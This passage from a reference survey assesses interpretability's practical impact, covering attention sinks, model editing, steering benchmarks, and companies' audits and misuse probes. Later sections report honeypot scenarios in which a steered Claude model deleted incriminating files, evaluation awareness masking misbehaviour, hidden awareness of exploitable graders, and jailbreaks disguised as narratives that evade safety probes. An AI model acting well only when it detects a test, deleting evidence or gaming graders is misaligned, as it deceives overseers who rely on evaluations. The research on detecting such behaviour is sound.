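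Removing the sink doesn't explain all of this improvement. The gate in the last row left the sink almost intact and still achieved nearly half the reduction in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate's non-linearity, which lets each head compute a wider range of functions. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports a separate test in which such gates removed the sinks with little effect on perplexity.

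The benefit may be larger for long texts. At 32,000 tokens, the models with and without the gate were nearly equal. After Qiu and colleagues made the final extension to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a long-text test, and the ungated one scored 31.7. They suggest that sinks adapt poorly when a model is extended, but they have no rigorous explanation.

### Remedies in recent open models

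Several open models now include a remedy for attention sinks. The conference version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* states that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses the most effective gate, and LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8 kept the combination of gated attention and Gated DeltaNet. According to Raschka's *gated attention*, the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 has 15 gated attention layers and 45 Gated DeltaNet layers, which don't need the gate because they don't use softmax attention.

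OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, follow Miller's idea. They replace the constant 1 in the softmax formula with a learned number, as *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) explains. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites both Miller's post and StreamingLLM, which is good evidence that the work on sinks inspired this part of the design. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash has a similar component.

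Other developers have managed without a learned sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test of the one used in gpt-oss, in which some heads still used the first token as a sink. Perplexity didn't clearly improve, so the developers left the learned sink out. It may not fully replace massive activations in gpt-oss either. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) points out that the learned sink has an attention score but no value vector, so it can't supply the constant that Sun and colleagues described.

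Controlled experiments on gates also lag behind their use. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that it covers models of up to 15 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, while developers now deploy much larger models on longer texts.

### Did explaining sinks lead to the gates?

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 210 studies, describes how engineers first exploited sinks, researchers began to explain them in 2024, and from 2025 developers used the explanations to remove them. If this account is right, the gates in Qwen would be a clear success for interpretability.

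In June 2023, three months before StreamingLLM, Bondarenko and colleagues had already published *Quantizable Transformers*, which explained what the attention heads were doing and proposed a gate based directly on that explanation. Qiu and colleagues write that they started instead from gates, which had been common in neural networks for decades, and wanted to isolate what they contribute to attention. They examined sinks while analysing why some of their gates worked better than others, though they call *Quantizable Transformers* the most closely related work.

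The interpretation of sinks therefore *inspired* the 2023 gate and the remedy in gpt-oss, but it is only *acknowledged* as a source of Qwen's gate. It may have mattered more to the decision to use that gate, since Alibaba Cloud said when announcing Qwen3-Next that it included the gate partly to remove attention sinks and massive activations. Nothing suggests that the interpretation was *needed*, because a team testing gates without it could have found the same design from benchmark scores.

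Researchers still disagree about why sinks exist. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports the softmax account. On a simple task, a softmax model developed a sink, while a model without the sum-to-one rule solved the task equally well without one. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) argues that a sink already works as an implicit gate. In the earlier example, the sink leaves 1.3% of the weight for the other two tokens, which is equivalent to multiplying their average value, 4.5, by 0.013.

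Su and colleagues also cover explanations that sinks keep tokens from blending together over many layers, or that they stabilise training. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, have since traced massive activations to a single dimension in the input to one layer that acts as a switch. Qiu and colleagues had found a way to prevent such activations more than a year earlier.

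### Registers in vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In several such models, a few patches of plain background had unusually large activations and received much of the attention, so they appeared as bright specks in the attention maps.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Timothée Darcet and colleagues proposed that vision transformers were reusing some patches that contain little information of their own to store information about the whole image. They added *registers*, learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image, to hold that information instead.

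Registers made the attention maps smooth. Adding four registers, the usual number, increases computation by less than 2%. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) summarises the effect on accuracy as neutral or slightly positive. Registers most clearly benefit methods that use a model's internal maps to locate objects in a picture. For one such method, Darcet and colleagues found much cleaner maps in the models DINOv2 and DeiT-III, and a smaller difference in OpenCLIP.

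Registers may have worked for a different reason than Darcet and colleagues gave. Sun and colleagues replaced every register's activations, in every layer, with their averages over 10,000 images. Accuracy should have dropped if the registers held information about the particular image. It stayed at 87.0% in the largest DINOv2 model and fell only from 81.9% to 81.7% in the smallest. Sun and colleagues conclude that registers supply constants, much as massive activations do in language models. They tested only classification, so registers may still carry image information that matters for other tasks.

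*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. A single token could reproduce most of the effect of four trained registers, which suggests that registers mainly hold large activations.

The finding is both *inspiring* and *adopted*. The official DINOv2 release includes versions with registers, and *ViT-5* (2026), an updated design for vision transformers, uses four registers by default. *ViT-5* keeps them partly for a new reason, which is that they work well with its method of encoding each patch's position. Registers were probably not *needed* for accuracy, which barely changed.

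### Interpretability or debugging

Whether these cases count as successes for interpretability depends on how the field is defined. This reference classifies work by its main aim. Another approach is to classify it by method, according to whether the researchers examined a model's internals and tested their explanation by changing something.

| Work | Main aim | Interpretability by aim? | By method? |
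|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus | Explain and improve image networks | Yes | Yes |
| BERT outliers (2021) | Explain BERT | Yes | Yes |
| LLM.int8() | Run models in less memory | No | Yes |
| Bondarenko and colleagues | Make models easier to quantize | No | Yes |
| StreamingLLM | Handle endless conversations | No | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | Explain extreme activations | Yes | Yes |
| Qiu and colleagues | Improve attention and learn why gates help | Mostly no | Yes |
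| Registers | Remove faults from image features | Unclear | Yes |

All four cases count as interpretability if the field is defined by its method, which is examining a model's internals. If it is defined by its aim of understanding models, only the 2013 filter changes and perhaps the registers count, since the remedies for outliers and sinks came mostly from engineers. A critic and a defender of the field could therefore agree on every fact about StreamingLLM and still draw opposite conclusions about interpretability's influence.

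Judging by aim undercounts the field's successes, because it excludes engineers who adopt interpretability methods to fix a model. Judging by method gives the field too much credit, since engineers inspected activations for faults long before interpretability was a field and would do so without it.

The engineers seem to have taken little directly from researchers whose aim was to explain models. Bondarenko and colleagues cite the 2019 BERT studies as agreeing with their own observations, not as the source of them. Xiao and colleagues found attention sinks by plotting attention maps, a standard way of looking inside transformers, but they looked because their system had failed. Darcet had helped to build DINOv2, one of the models whose oddities he studied.

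The dates also suggest that practical failures prompted the design changes more than explanations did. In 2019, researchers had described attention heads that do nothing, but the design changes came only in 2023, once the same behaviour was interfering with quantization and long conversations.

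## Controlled tests against ordinary methods

To find out whether an interpretability method does a job better than the tools engineers already have, researchers have to try both on the same task and score them the same way. The history of a design can show where an idea came from, but not whether it works better than the alternatives.

The result of a test can depend on which methods are compared. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of making a language model work a given concept into its answers, scoring each from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in a prompt scored 0.894, while SAEs scored 0.165. Four other interpretability methods scored between 0.026 and 0.127, so a paper that compared only these five methods could have reported SAEs as an improvement.

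The audit by Moshkovitz and colleagues found that comparisons within the field are common. Orgad and colleagues blame incentives. Mainstream researchers have to show gains on established benchmarks, while interpretability researchers have no agreed standard to meet.

Even researchers who look for strong baselines can be slow to find them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for settings where sparse autoencoders (SAEs) should help classify text. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say they were "initially tricked by promising results" several times. Each time, the advantage disappeared once they found a strong enough ordinary method.

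### Editing a fact with ROME

Before editing any facts in a model, such as the city where a building stands, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where the model recalls them. Their method, *causal tracing*, runs the model three times:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
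2. The model reads the same text, but with random noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle". It now tends to get the answer wrong.
3. The researchers repeat the noisy run but restore the saved activations at one token and one layer.

The effect of that token and layer is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. If the noise cuts the probability from 0.90 to 0.05 and the restored activations raise it to 0.35, the effect is 0.30.

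Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On average, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. MLPs contributed more at that token than attention did (peaks of 6.6 and 1.6 points). Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name.

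They then used this account to build an editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one weight matrix *W* in an MLP as a memory that returns the value *Wk* when it receives the key *k*. To make a key *k*\* return a new value *v*\*, ROME changes the matrix to

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) ÷ [(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*]

The key is the average of the MLP's internal activations at the end of the subject's name, taken over several short texts. An optimisation step finds a value that makes the model give the new answer without much changing its other answers about the subject. *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it limits damage to other memories.

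Suppose *W* is (3, 5) and the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), so the memory returns 3. If we ignore *C*, ROME makes it return 7 by adding 4 × (1, 0) to *W*, which gives (7, 5). The key (0, 1) still returns 5, but the result for an overlapping key, (0.6, 0.8), changes from 5.8 to 8.2. In this way, an edit can also change the results for similar subjects.

Meng and colleagues tested the editing methods on false facts, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They checked whether the edited model preferred the new answer, whether it still did so when they reworded the prompt, and whether it kept the right answers for similar subjects.

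| Editor, on GPT-2 XL | Original prompt | Reworded prompt | Similar subjects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning also changed answers about similar subjects, and the limited version often failed on reworded prompts. ROME largely avoided both problems, but Knowledge Neurons, which also came from interpretability research, hardly worked. On an older and easier test, ROME was only about as good as its competitors. It edits one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues presented it as a tool for studying memory, not as a practical way to update models.

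### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

ROME seemed to be a clear case of understanding that led to a better method. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) directly tested the link between the understanding and the method. If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best at the layers where tracing gives the largest effect for that fact.

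"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each one at several layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

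Part of the reason may be that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues found much the same with other measures of success, including performance on reworded prompts. They also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation, even on a task they had designed to resemble tracing.

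They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. Information builds up over the layers, so an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. If so, causal tracing can correctly identify where a model stores a fact without reliably showing where an engineer should change it, and a successful edit doesn't confirm the explanation that suggested it.

This weakens the claim that understanding produced ROME, but doesn't refute it. Hase and colleagues note that tracing showed the importance of the last token of the subject's name, and that ROME does work better there on average. The form of the update came from treating an MLP as a memory, an idea with several sources. Models of such memories date from 1972, and David Bau and colleagues had edited an image generator in a similar way in 2020. Interpretability therefore inspired ROME, but one of its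 findings, about which layer stores each fact, contributed little to ROME's success.

Some users of ROME now skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of edits to moral judgements, ran ROME at the default layer in the EasyEdit software package. That default may come from earlier tracing, but the researchers didn't need to locate anything in their own model.

ROME's advantage over fine-tuning is also less certain now. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) argues that fine-tuning had looked weak because researchers implemented it badly. A corrected version that adjusts only selected parts of the model outperformed state-of-the-art editors, and it handled 100,000 edits and models with up to 72 billion parameters. Those parts were chosen by trying different positions, not by tracing facts. This doesn't show that fine-tuning would have outperformed ROME in the 2022 comparison,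 but the version tested there may have been weaker than it needed to be.

### Representation fine-tuning

LoRA, the most common low-compute alternative to full fine-tuning, trains a small addition to a model's weights. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) adjusts the activations instead, and *ReFT* (2024) cites intervention-based interpretability research as its main motivation.

In that earlier work, researchers looked for a few directions in a model's activations that carry a concept. They tested their guess by replacing the values along those directions with values from a different input. If *h* is the original list of activations, *s* is the list from the other input and *R* reads off the chosen directions, the result is

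*h* + *R*ᵀ(*Rs* − *Rh*)

The main version of ReFT, LoReFT, replaces the borrowed values *Rs* with values that it learns to compute:

Φ(*h*) = *h* + *R*ᵀ(*Wh* + *b* − *Rh*)

Here *Rh* gives the activations' current values along the chosen directions, and *Wh* + *b* gives the values they should have for the task. Suppose *h* is (3, 2) and *R* picks out only the first number. If *Wh* + *b* is 5, LoReFT adds 5 − 3 = 2 to the first number and leaves the second unchanged, giving (5, 2). Training adjusts *R*, *W* and *b*.

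*HEFT* (2025), a later paper on efficient fine-tuning, reports that in the original experiments LoReFT trained 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than a typical LoRA set-up and often did better, particularly on commonsense reasoning.

AxBench also compares LoReFT directly with LoRA. LoReFT averaged 0.741 at steering and LoRA 0.615, and LoReFT scored higher in all four combinations of model and layer. Zhengxuan Wu and several colleagues worked on both ReFT and AxBench, so the result isn't independent confirmation.

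Researchers still use the method. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats LoReFT as a competitive baseline for new steering methods, and *Beyond Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applies the same kind of intervention to networks that classify points in a graph. These are research uses and don't show that companies have replaced LoRA with ReFT in their products. Still, ReFT is one of the better examples of interpretability's influence, because the technique for testing explanations and the technique for training models have nearly the same formula.

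### AxBench

AxBench covers detecting a concept in a text and steering a model towards it, two tasks that interpretability researchers often cite as practical uses of their methods. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from a public list of labels for SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, they used 72 training examples that a language model wrote to include the concept and 72 without it. The detection test also included difficult examples without the concept, which used a related word in a different sense.

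The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to add the concept to the answers. A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Wu and colleagues combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean, which a low rating reduces sharply. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and any zero makes the score zero.

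| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts, smaller model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a simpler ReFT, new in this study) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
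| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting was the best method for steering, and its lead was greater on the larger model. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the 2-billion-parameter model to about 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter model, while no interpretability-based method improved nearly as much.

Results were closer on detection, where probes and the difference between averages did slightly better than prompting. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so most of the task required no access to the model's activations. Wu and colleagues say that this classifier benefits from statistical quirks in text written by a language model, and the differences might be larger on natural text.

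A method can be good at detection but bad at steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but almost useless for steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve their steering.

The steering test is the right comparison for judging usefulness, although it could be called unfair. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, which gives prompting a large advantage, but a developer who wants to control a model has that advantage too. A better objection is that the SAE labels were poor. They were written by an automatic process and often described single words, missing more abstract ideas. Wu and colleagues accept that this partly explains the low SAE scores.

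Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up that objection in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched SAE features to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, they labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active mostly in posts with that tag. They removed features with little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, steering with these features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench.

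This is a partial reversal, since prompting still did better, as Jørgensen and Hansen state, although their full title says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They took LoRA's score from the original study, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on their concepts than it had before, possibly because the labels were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that bad labels hid much of what SAEs can do. It also weakens one of the main attractions of SAEs, finding features without labelled data. They call this kind of steering "controlled damage" to a model and see more use for it in research than in products.

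### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of SAEs on a practical safety problem, recognising prompts that ask for something harmful. They thought SAEs might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data than a probe on ordinary activations.

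The training set had 4,046 prompts, and a further 3,850 from other sources tested how well the probes generalised. Some harmful prompts came with jailbreaks, which are tricks to get round a model's refusal training. Some harmless ones contained a harmful text but asked only how many words it had or told the model to ignore it. The researchers kept some tricks of each kind out of the training set. They compared probes on layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2:

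- An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts.
- A probe that used one SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data.
- A probe that used about 20 SAE features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.
- Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

An ordinary probe also did worse when it was given the SAE's reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals, which suggests that the SAE loses information about harmful intent.

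SAEs helped in one way, by quickly revealing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as closing brackets, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. The researchers removed these differences before the final test, which probably helped the ordinary probes. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could detect such problems about as well.

Smith and colleagues also based their pessimism on negative results from other studies, on steering in AxBench, on classification by Kantamneni and colleagues, and on making models forget dangerous knowledge. These studies aren't all independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind project and the classification study. The DeepMind team then gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among others.

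### What the SAE failures count against

In the discussion that followed, Anthropic's Sam Marks argued that the test was weak evidence about SAEs. He saw no strong reason to expect a classifier to generalise better when it uses only a few concepts, so even a perfect SAE might not help. If so, the failure counts against this use of interpretability in general. Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap suggested the SAE hadn't found the right concepts.

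They also disagreed about whether the winning method, a linear probe, counts as interpretability. Marks would call a probe an ordinary baseline if researchers use it only to classify and never examine the direction it learned. This reference classes probes as interpretability tools, and by that classification one interpretability method beat another. The experiment doesn't show that probes beat ordinary methods, because Smith and colleagues report no comparison with a prompted or fine-tuned classifier. They did expect probes to be useful for monitoring that takes little compute, and companies have since put some into products.

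Marks thinks some tasks would suit interpretability better. He and his colleagues experimented on a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They reduced this bias by removing SAE features related to gender, without using examples that separated gender from profession, which other methods usually need. But deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks still defends the argument for this kind of use, but accepts that the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it had seemed.

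A few successes have so far held up against ordinary methods. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text, and did better than their baselines. Smith and colleagues consider such cases niche because the concept is simple and easy for an SAE to capture.

### Benchmarks for interpretability itself

AxBench measures whether a method is useful for a task, whereas the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a method correctly identifies what happens inside a model. *MIB* uses four tasks: working out who receives an object in a sentence, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

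One part of the benchmark concerns circuits. Researchers keep the proposed circuit and replace the activations in the rest of the model with activations from a different input. *Faithfulness* is the share of the model's behaviour that remains:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) ÷ (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

The score is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the other input. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit 0 and the proposed circuit 3, faithfulness is 0.75. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and average its distance from 1, so that one favorable size can't determine a method's result. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best methods had an average distance of 0.01 on the sentence task and 0.18 on the harder science questions. Random circuits had an average distance of 0.74 on both.

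The other part tests whether a method can find a particular concept. To add 17 and 25, a person carries a one. If some features in the model represent that carried digit, replacing them with their values from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama, these replacements had the predicted effect 54% of the time with distributed alignment search, which learns the relevant directions from labelled examples. They worked 47% of the time with the model's ordinary neurons and 38% with SAE features, averaged over layers. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons for this purpose.

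These comparisons let the field measure progress. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a later competition improved on both parts, for instance by combining several methods for finding circuits. But a perfect score wouldn't show that a method is useful to a developer, because the competition only compares interpretability methods with each other on interpretation tasks. Hase and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since they found that knowing where a model stores a fact was almost no help in changing it.

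The wider field still lacks the standardised data on explainability that Stanford HAI found missing. Almost all leading developers publish their models' scores on tests of ability, so it is easier to check whether models have become better at mathematics than whether they have become easier to explain.

### Which tasks have favoured interpretability

Interpretability methods have done best against ordinary methods when researchers had labelled examples and wanted a small addition to a model that needed little compute. LoReFT did better than LoRA in its developers' tests, and simple probes are accurate detectors, though their lead over prompting in AxBench was tiny. In 2022, interpretability methods were also better at making precise edits to single facts, but corrected versions of fine-tuning have put that advantage in doubt.

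Interpretability methods have done worst when a developer can say what they want in words. Prompting uses what the model has learned about following instructions, and it improves as models get better at following them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have lost to simpler methods in most direct tests, including tests run by people who had hoped SAEs would win.

All these experiments used models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026, mostly with fewer than 10 billion parameters. If the trend in AxBench continues, prompting will have an even larger lead on current models. Probes might also gain from larger models, but the comparisons don't cover that.

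The tests also provide little evidence about discovery, where nobody knows in advance what to ask for or label. Smith and colleagues still see promise in SAEs for investigating mysterious failures. Marks sees promise in cases where no available data separates the wanted behaviour from the unwanted. One participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise often, because the effort needed for interpretability could go into collecting the missing data instead.

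## How AI companies use interpretability when building and releasing models

Most of the controlled tests used small models, but AI companies describe using interpretability on their largest models, in research papers and in *system cards*, the reports they publish on a new model's abilities and risks. They use it mainly to audit models before release and to catch misuse afterwards. The best-known experiments that use interpretability in training involve small open models.

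### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 *honeypots*, invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model misbehaved in none of them, while Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11%. But more than 80% of the time, the new model wrote that the scenario looked like a test. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*, and it is a problem because a model that behaves well after spotting a test may behave worse in real use.

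Anthropic used steering to find out how much the awareness mattered:

1. Researchers compared versions of the model from different points in training. Four SAE features had become more active on tests of this kind, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content".
2. They added six more SAE features and four directions from pairs of prompts. For one pair, they took the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those for the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".
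3. They subtracted one direction at a time from the model's activations while it worked through the honeypots.
4. As a control, they did the same with ten random SAE features.

Subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Subtracting some of them also made it start misbehaving, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, though the rate was 5% or lower for most directions. The random features reduced the mentions by less and caused no misbehaviour.

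This is good evidence that the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests. The control makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. The control is weaker for the four prompt-pair directions, because Anthropic matched the size of the random features only to the other SAE features.

The 8% figure comes from a steered model, which isn't the model people use, so it doesn't show how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use. It is also the highest of 14 results, at steering strengths that the researchers had tuned to produce visible effects. With only 100 prompts, the result is consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 15%. In one scenario the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning aloud first, which is unusual, and Anthropic accepts that the steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

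The effect also varied between tests:

| Test | Mentions a test | Misbehaviour | Highest misbehaviour after subtraction | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On research sabotage, the steered model still behaved far better than Sonnet 4, so awareness of tests can't explain most of that improvement. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the subtraction and misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4 on some honeypot runs. Anthropic concludes that later training also improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

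The researchers then checked whether the features matter without steering. They collected 1,000 answers from the earlier version and looked at those that didn't mention a test. The four features that had grown during training predicted which of these answers were misaligned only slightly better than chance.

Anthropic didn't need interpretability to discover the awareness, since anyone could read it in the transcripts. Another method in the audit used only the scores that two models give each possible next token:

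amplified score = new model's score + α × (new model's score − old model's score)

If the old model gives a word a score of 1, the new model gives it 3 and α is 1, the amplified score is 5. Sampling from these scores exaggerates whatever has changed between the models. The amplified Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested more often and earlier. Steering added evidence that awareness of being tested affected what the model did, possibly even in answers that never mentioned a test.

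Anthropic released the model and described it as very likely one of the most trustworthy available. The company recommended using more realistic tests, the usual remedy for this problem, and making internal audits a standard part of safety testing before release. The audit therefore influenced how Anthropic evaluates models, but there is much less sign that it affected how Anthropic builds them.

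### Audits in 2026

Anthropic has since developed a way to turn activations into ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the method, which starts with two copies of the model being studied. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. Both receive a higher reward when the rebuilt activation matches the original more closely.

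During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without writing that it was one. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, but these can still be false, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents tasked with finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. The agents did better than the baselines, while SAEs in earlier work often failed to beat theirs.

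System cards from June 2026 report similar findings. Anthropic writes in the card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use. So far this ability has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

According to Digital Applied's (2026) guide to the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where it had good opportunities to exploit the grader. It almost never mentioned this in writing, so only interpretability tools revealed it. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example by making it hedge more, but not the code itself. This finding is closer to model-building than a check on a finished model would be, because a developer could use it to repair the training environments, though it doesn't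 show whether Anthropic did so.

### Why a probe costs little to run

A company can watch for misuse by having a second language model read every conversation, but that model has to process all the text itself. A probe reuses activations that the main model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate the cost for a probe that reads every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each:

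2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

The factor of 2 is there because the probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe.

### Probes in Claude

Anthropic's misuse classifiers are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first published system increased computing costs by 23%, which made it hard to use widely. Cunningham and colleagues compared four later set-ups and paid people to attack each one. They counted a serious failure when an attack extracted detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

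| Set-up | Computing cost | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

In the last set-up, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes. The system sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores. The probe accounts for only part of the reduction in computation. Checking in two stages and running the classifiers more efficiently had already cut computation to 27.8% of the original amount, and switching to the probe cut it by a further factor of eight.

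It is less certain that the probe made the system safer. Attackers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, but at the previous set-up's rate they would have found only one or two anyway. Stronger evidence comes from a fixed set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges, on which the probe nearly matched the Haiku classifier. The two made fairly different mistakes, so together they did better than either alone. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

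Probes have also improved quickly. In 2025, Anthropic found that linear probes performed only about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model.

### Probes in Gemini

Google has put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses, drawing on *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The paper's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from requests for help with legitimate security work. The overall error in the table counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

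| Classifier | Overall error | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Attacks missed when disguised in a narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13.4% | 33.9% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55.4% | 41.8% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.18% | 99.1% | 47.6% |

The selected probe performed nearly as well as the two larger Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The simple probe failed on long prompts because it averages its scores over the whole text. If ten consecutive tokens out of 100,000 score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.0005. The selected probe uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, which here is 5. This let Kramár and colleagues train it on short prompts alone. Training on long ones gave a similar result but cost 22 times as much.

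Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they consulted only when the probe was unsure. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone, though the margins of error overlap, and it cost about a fiftieth as much. However, the selected probe missed more than 40% of attacks disguised in a narrative, and the researchers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

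### Newer monitors

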